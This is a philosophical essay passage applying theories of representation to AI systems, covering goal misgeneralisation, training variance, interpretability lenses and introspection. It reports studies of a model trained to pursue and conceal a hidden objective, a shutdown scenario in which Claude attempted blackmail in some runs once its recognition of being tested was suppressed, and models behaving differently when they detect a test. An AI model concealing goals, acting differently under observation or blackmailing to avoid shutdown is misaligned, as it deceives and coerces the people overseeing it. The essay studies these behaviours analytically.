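If history helps determine what a network's states represent, examining its weights can never be enough to establish what they represent. But developers can test the effect of history more easily than biologists can. Dalla Riva could train the same small network with and without brackets and see what difference it made, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of frogs without flies.

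### Lies and literal meaning

Teleosemantics has also interested some researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. They want to tell when a system's statements reflect what its inner states register. In one version they discuss, a symbol means whatever optimisation has shaped it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a territory rather than the reverse. The two carry equal information about each other, but the mapmaker adjusts only the map to fit the territory.

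Lies are hard to fit into this definition. A liar chooses her words for their effect on the hearer rather than their accuracy, so the definition seems to imply that her words mean nothing, or mean whatever effect she wants. But a lie must mean something definite to be false. We can describe lying as trying to give someone a belief we don't hold, but this doesn't explain what the words literally mean. One suggestion is that the community of speakers maintains literal meaning by correcting people who misuse words. Even supporters of this suggestion admit that it makes literal meaning somewhat vague.

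Millikan's theory deals with lies more easily, because the meaning of a sentence doesn't depend on why a particular speaker chose it. People have kept responding to sentences like "the bridge is safe" because doing so helped them when the bridge was safe. So the sentence means that the bridge is safe even when a liar says it.

By the same reasoning, a chatbot's sentences can get their ordinary meanings from the people who speak the language, even if its inner states represent only text. Its answer about the Great Wall is false on any of these theories. To call it a lie, we would also have to show that some state in the chatbot represented the truth, and that the chatbot gave the answer to make the user believe something else. Finding a component that responds to popular claims would not show either of these things.

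## Unintended behaviour in trained systems, 2020 to 2026

Behaviour is "unintended" here if the developer did not intend it, as when a chatbot repeats a myth about the Great Wall. This definition leaves open whether the system represents what drives the behaviour and, separately, whether it can report it. Researchers have studied unintended behaviour in systems small enough to test thoroughly, and in larger ones where they planted the cause themselves.

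### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the level, and earned nothing for anything else. The training levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles skilfully.

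This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system in new conditions competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. It differs from a loss of skill, which would leave the agent stuck or dead. Langosco and colleagues define the difference by comparing two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = sum over possible goals R of [probability of τ given R × prior probability of R]

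p_device(τ) = sum over goalless mechanisms d of [probability of τ given d × prior probability of d]

An agent misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new conditions and p_agent is on average greater than p_device. The researchers tested this definition on a simple grid. The calculated probability that an agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for one that reliably went to the place where its goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got lost from a new starting point.

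The definition requires only that some goal describes the behaviour well, even if nothing in the agent represents that goal. This matters because a description can fit the behaviour without identifying a purpose. In Millikan's example, the rule of chasing anything of the right apparent size describes male hoverflies almost perfectly, but following it is not one of their purposes.

The agent's success rate alone does not show whether it is seeking the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin still often runs into it. The paper *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, reports that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

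When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original result and reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Varying the reward's position helped less in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

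### Applying the theories of content

The table below applies theories of content to the coin agent. Its verdicts are not claims made by Millikan, Dretske, Neander or Shea. Suppose the network contains a state, G, that registers the way onward, perhaps over a ledge or through a gap, and steers the agent along it. The real network may contain no state with such a clear role. In training, the way onward always led to both the end of the level and the coin.

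| Theory | What G represents | Is running past a moved coin an error? | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | The way to the coin | Yes, G is false | Failure wherever the way onward and the way to the coin differ |
| Dretske | Either the way to the coin or the way to the end | Unsettled | Breaking the link between coin and end in training will change the behaviour |
| Neander | The way to the end | No | The agent will pass coins wherever they are |
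| Shea | Probably the way to the coin | Yes, the agent fails at its task | The same as Millikan's |
| Deployment functions | The way to the coin, if people use the agent to fetch coins | Yes, for those users | Nothing about where the agent will run |

On Millikan's theory, the consumer of G is whatever moves the agent. The agent's movements earned a reward only because the coin lay in the direction it moved, so G represents the way to the coin. Alternatively, the agent might have two purposes that, like the hoverfly's, it doesn't represent: to keep going right and to get the coin. It would then fulfil the first and fail at the second when the coin is moved.

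Shea's theory gives a similar result. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes a backward-looking standard of success from Shea. By that standard, reaching the coin was a success because it reinforced the behaviour. Reaching an empty end of the level can't have reinforced it, because the end was never empty in training. G's relation to the way to the coin also explains the past successes most directly.

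The agent's behaviour suggests that the coin hardly affects where the agent goes. On Neander's theory, if G counts as a sensory representation, G would correctly represent the way to the end, even though the agent isn't doing what its developers wanted.

Dretske's theory has the same difficulty here as with the magnetic bacteria. Training connected G to movement because G indicated the way to the reward, but G indicated the way to the end just as reliably. His appeal to further learning doesn't help, because the researchers tested the agent without training it further.

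Someone who knew only that G means "the way to the coin" would wrongly expect the agent to turn aside for a coin in plain view. As with the kimu, the low content gives better predictions, but only an experiment can show what that content is. Even "the way to the end" turned out to be slightly wrong. The network had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Using 950 images from the game, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate rose near the end wall and that the coin had no discernible effect on it. They then made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went straight through and kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. So the actor had learned to go right, even though the critic had learned to assign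 a high value to being at the wall.

Moving 2 per cent of the coins changed the correlation, which changed what the agent learned to do. This supports Dretske's idea that a past correlation is a structuring cause, but one can predict the result without deciding what G represents.

### A yellow line and a yellow gem

The history of rewards does even less to settle the content in another of these experiments. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. The reward in training was always both yellow and a line, so the history doesn't determine whether the agent was supposed to find yellow things or lines. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which considers teleosemantics for AI systems, cites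 Fodor's worry that functions leave content indeterminate, and this maze is a clear example of that indeterminacy.

On Neander's theory, we could say that the agent represents yellow things, since it responds mostly to colour. But we would have learned that from the test, not from the training. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is meant to collect lines, so whether the behaviour is an error depends on what the developer wanted.

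A system can also keep pursuing a goal that was useful only as a means after it stops being useful. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest took one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting keys had a selected-effect function, much as a craving for sweet things does, and the agent kept doing it when it no longer served that function. Langosco and colleagues make a similar comparison with people, who care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants.

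### When like training gives unlike behaviour

The coin agent behaved the same way when the researchers repeated its training from different random starting points, but other networks vary between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and in the starting weights of the small component that gave the answer. On new examples of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and any two copies agreed on an average of 93.1 per cent of the answers.

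The researchers then tested the copies on sentences for which a common shortcut gives the wrong answer. The shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from any other that contains all its words. This often works, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies scored between 0 and 66 per cent, averaging 19, compared with 50 for guessing.

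Suppose, for illustration, that only 4 in every 1,000 training examples distinguish the shortcut from a rule that uses grammar. A network that follows the shortcut then loses at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, well within the 1.2-point spread among the copies. Training therefore does little to favour either rule, and chance can determine which one a network learns.

Training rewarded the same thing in all 100 copies of the network, but one copy got every swapped sentence wrong and another got most of them right. This makes it hard to predict a network's behaviour from a description of what its training rewarded. It also counts against assigning functions to whole networks. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the network's error in training, but all 100 configurations reduced that error by nearly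 the same amount despite behaving differently.

A teleosemanticist can answer by giving functions to the parts of each copy. Perhaps in one copy training strengthened a component that registers shared words, and in another a component that registers who did what to whom. The two copies would then contain states with different contents, which would explain why they behave differently. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) offers some evidence for this kind of difference, reporting that the more successful copies used features of grammar, while the others did something closer to comparing lists of words. It also reports a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate basins, which means that gradually changing the weights of a copy in one group into those of a copy in the other requires passing through settings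 that perform worse.

The order of the training examples differed between copies, so their histories were not quite identical. A complete record of the training, including the starting weights, would presumably determine how each copy turned out, but working out the result from that record would mean repeating the training. Most teleosemantic explanations cite a summary of what helped in the past, and that summary is not enough to determine how each copy turned out.

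The effect of chance on training results varies between models. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers trained a smaller and a larger version of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. The standard deviation of the error rate on the test set was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. They estimated that with unlimited test examples these figures would have been 0.21 and 2.08. The smaller model's runs therefore differed mostly because of which examples were in the test set, while the larger model's runs differed mostly in their actual performance. How well a training recipe predicts the result should therefore be measured for each model and each kind of behaviour.

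### A hidden objective

Unlike the coin agent, which cannot explain why it runs right, a language model can generate explanations of its behaviour, but these may be no more reliable than the fielder's account of how she catches a ball.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The model was trained to believe that the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback have certain biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and to satisfy those biases without telling the user. They trained this behaviour deliberately, as a stand-in for an objective that a developer instils unknowingly. They then asked four teams to investigate the model, and three discovered the objective.

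Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, later examined this model by a method they call the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates which words the activity in one layer of a network disposes it to produce, either immediately or later on. The researchers averaged, over 1,000 texts, how much a small change in that layer changes the activity in the final layer. If J is the resulting matrix, h is the layer's activity at one moment, and U is the matrix that converts final-layer activity into a score for each word, then:

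lens reading = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

The norm step rescales the activity, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The researchers sort the words by these proportions to get a short list they can read.

Researchers took readings as a model with a hidden objective began its answers, and looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words. These words appeared with every kind of prompt, including "What is 17 times 23?", but never appeared in a similar model without the objective. The finding suggests that training had left information about the objective in a form that the model could have put into words. It doesn't establish that this information causes the model to add chocolate to a recipe.

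### What the lens shows and what drives behaviour

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows why that gap matters. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in various languages, and the lens showed the name of the language. They then replaced, for example, the part of the model's activity corresponding to "Spanish" with the part corresponding to "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that they had inserted. The results were similar for eight passages. "Spanish" appeared on the lens in every task, but something else guided the continuation.

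Landau and Keren also hold that content depends partly on how a system uses a state. If so, the state on the lens might represent the language when the system names it or reasons about it, while a different state represents it when the system writes in it.

Information can also guide behaviour without appearing on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model text with lines of a fixed width. The model continued the text and broke the lines in about the right places, although no numbers appeared on the lens. When they asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties with the corresponding numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65 but didn't affect where it broke the lines. They found the same pattern across eleven passages.

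The model partly resembles the fielder, because it acts on information that it isn't disposed to put into words at the time. But unlike the catchers, it could usually give the right answer when asked. By Searle's standard, the count would be accessible in principle if the state that guides the line breaks also leads to the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the same state does both.

States that the lens shows sometimes affect what a model does. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut the model down that day. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and in 71 per cent of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed the activity corresponding to these words, the model wrote this in only 3 per cent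 of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of its original restraint, though in most runs after the removal it still refused, giving ethical reasons.

### Whether models can report their own states

Models can sometimes describe what training has made them do. Betley and colleagues reported in January 2025 that models fine-tuned to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training examples never described the behaviour. Such a description can be accurate even if it isn't based on the state that drives the model's choices. The model may have learned from the same examples both how to choose and how to describe someone who chooses that way.

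In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) requires a model's description of its own state to be accurate and to depend causally on that state, but not through the model reading its own earlier words. The model must also have registered that it is in the state before saying so, rather than merely having had a tendency to produce a certain word.

To test this, Lindsey put a chosen state into the model. He recorded the model's activity when asked about a word such as "bread", subtracted the average activity for other words, and added the result to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections didn't make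 it say yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it more agreeable. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. He acknowledges that his evidence for the last requirement is indirect.

In a related experiment on a model's own intentions, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's answer, and the model then said the answer had been an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity just before that word, the model accepted the answer as deliberate. Its claim about what it had meant therefore depended on its earlier inner state and not just on the text. The claim was also false in the second case, since Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

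*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports similar abilities in models from other developers and traces how one of them, Gemma3-27B, detects injections. Some components push the model towards answering "no". Earlier components respond to an injection by suppressing these, which allows the model to answer "yes". The ability was missing before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a second model, OLMo, it appeared with training that contrasts better and worse answers, and it did not depend on those answers covering any particular subject.

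Training presumably never involved injected concepts, so it can't have favoured components for detecting them. On a selected-effect theory, the ability to detect them therefore looks like a by-product or a new use of something else. The components involved may have a related function, such as detecting a mismatch between the model's activity and the conversation, but nobody has shown that they do.

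### Why a denial proves little

In most of Lindsey's trials, Claude Opus 4.1 did not report the injected concept, though the concept sometimes affected its answer anyway. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Lindsey points out that the model may have registered the injection while a tendency to refuse kept it from saying so, so the denial does not prove that it had no access to the concept.

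*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supports this possibility. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts or inner states. When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's activity associated with refusing requests, the model detected 63.8 per cent of injected concepts, up from 10.8 per cent, though its false alarms also rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. It named the right concept in 24.1 per cent of trials, up from 4.6 per cent.

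The change may not have made the model any better at telling whether something was there. After the change, it detected 63.8 per cent of cases with 7.3 per cent false alarms, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. A model with the same sensitivity but a stricter threshold for saying yes, detecting only 10.8 per cent, would raise a false alarm about once in 850 trials, which an experiment could easily record as zero. Under the standard assumptions behind d′, the original model could therefore have had the same information and used a stricter threshold. Phillips made the same suggestion about people with blindsight.

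A model may also have information but fail to report it, either because it learned in training to conceal it, as with Marks and colleagues' model, or because the question didn't bring the information into a form the model could report, as with the length of a line.

A real inability to report something would show only a lack of access consciousness, and accurate reports would not establish phenomenal consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside commentary on their work, concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

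### Whether the weights explain everything

As with Shea's device, a critic could say that none of these explanations needs to mention content, because a complete description of a network's weights and circuits would account for every missed coin and every denial. This is right for any single output, and Dretske could accept the point about triggering causes.

A single description of what a state represents can cover many different outputs. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model questions about France and replaced the activity corresponding to "France" with the activity corresponding to "China". The same replacement made the model give China's capital, language and continent. If we say that the state stands for France, we can predict all these changes, but we would not expect any of them from looking at a list of weights. Over a larger set of topics, however, the replacement produced the expected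 answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. The prediction also depends only on what the state does now, so a critic of teleosemantics could accept that the state represents France and deny that its history has anything to do with what it represents.

An agent's training history is more useful for deciding what has gone wrong. A second developer might also want an agent that collects coins but accidentally program the reward for reaching the wall. This agent would run past coins too, and its circuits might be identical to those of the first agent. But it would be doing what its training rewarded, so the remedy would be to correct the reward. Langosco and colleagues stress that goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct, in which case the remedy is to vary the training. A developer could not work out which mistake she had made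 from the circuits alone, or from her intentions, since both developers wanted the same thing.

She could find out from a record of what the training rewarded, and a selected-effect function summarises such a record. This is a good reason to use historical functions in explaining unintended behaviour, but a weaker reason to talk about content. Once we know that training rewarded the first agent for getting coins, and that the agent learned to go right because the coins were always there, it is hard to see what saying that G was about the coin would add to the explanation.
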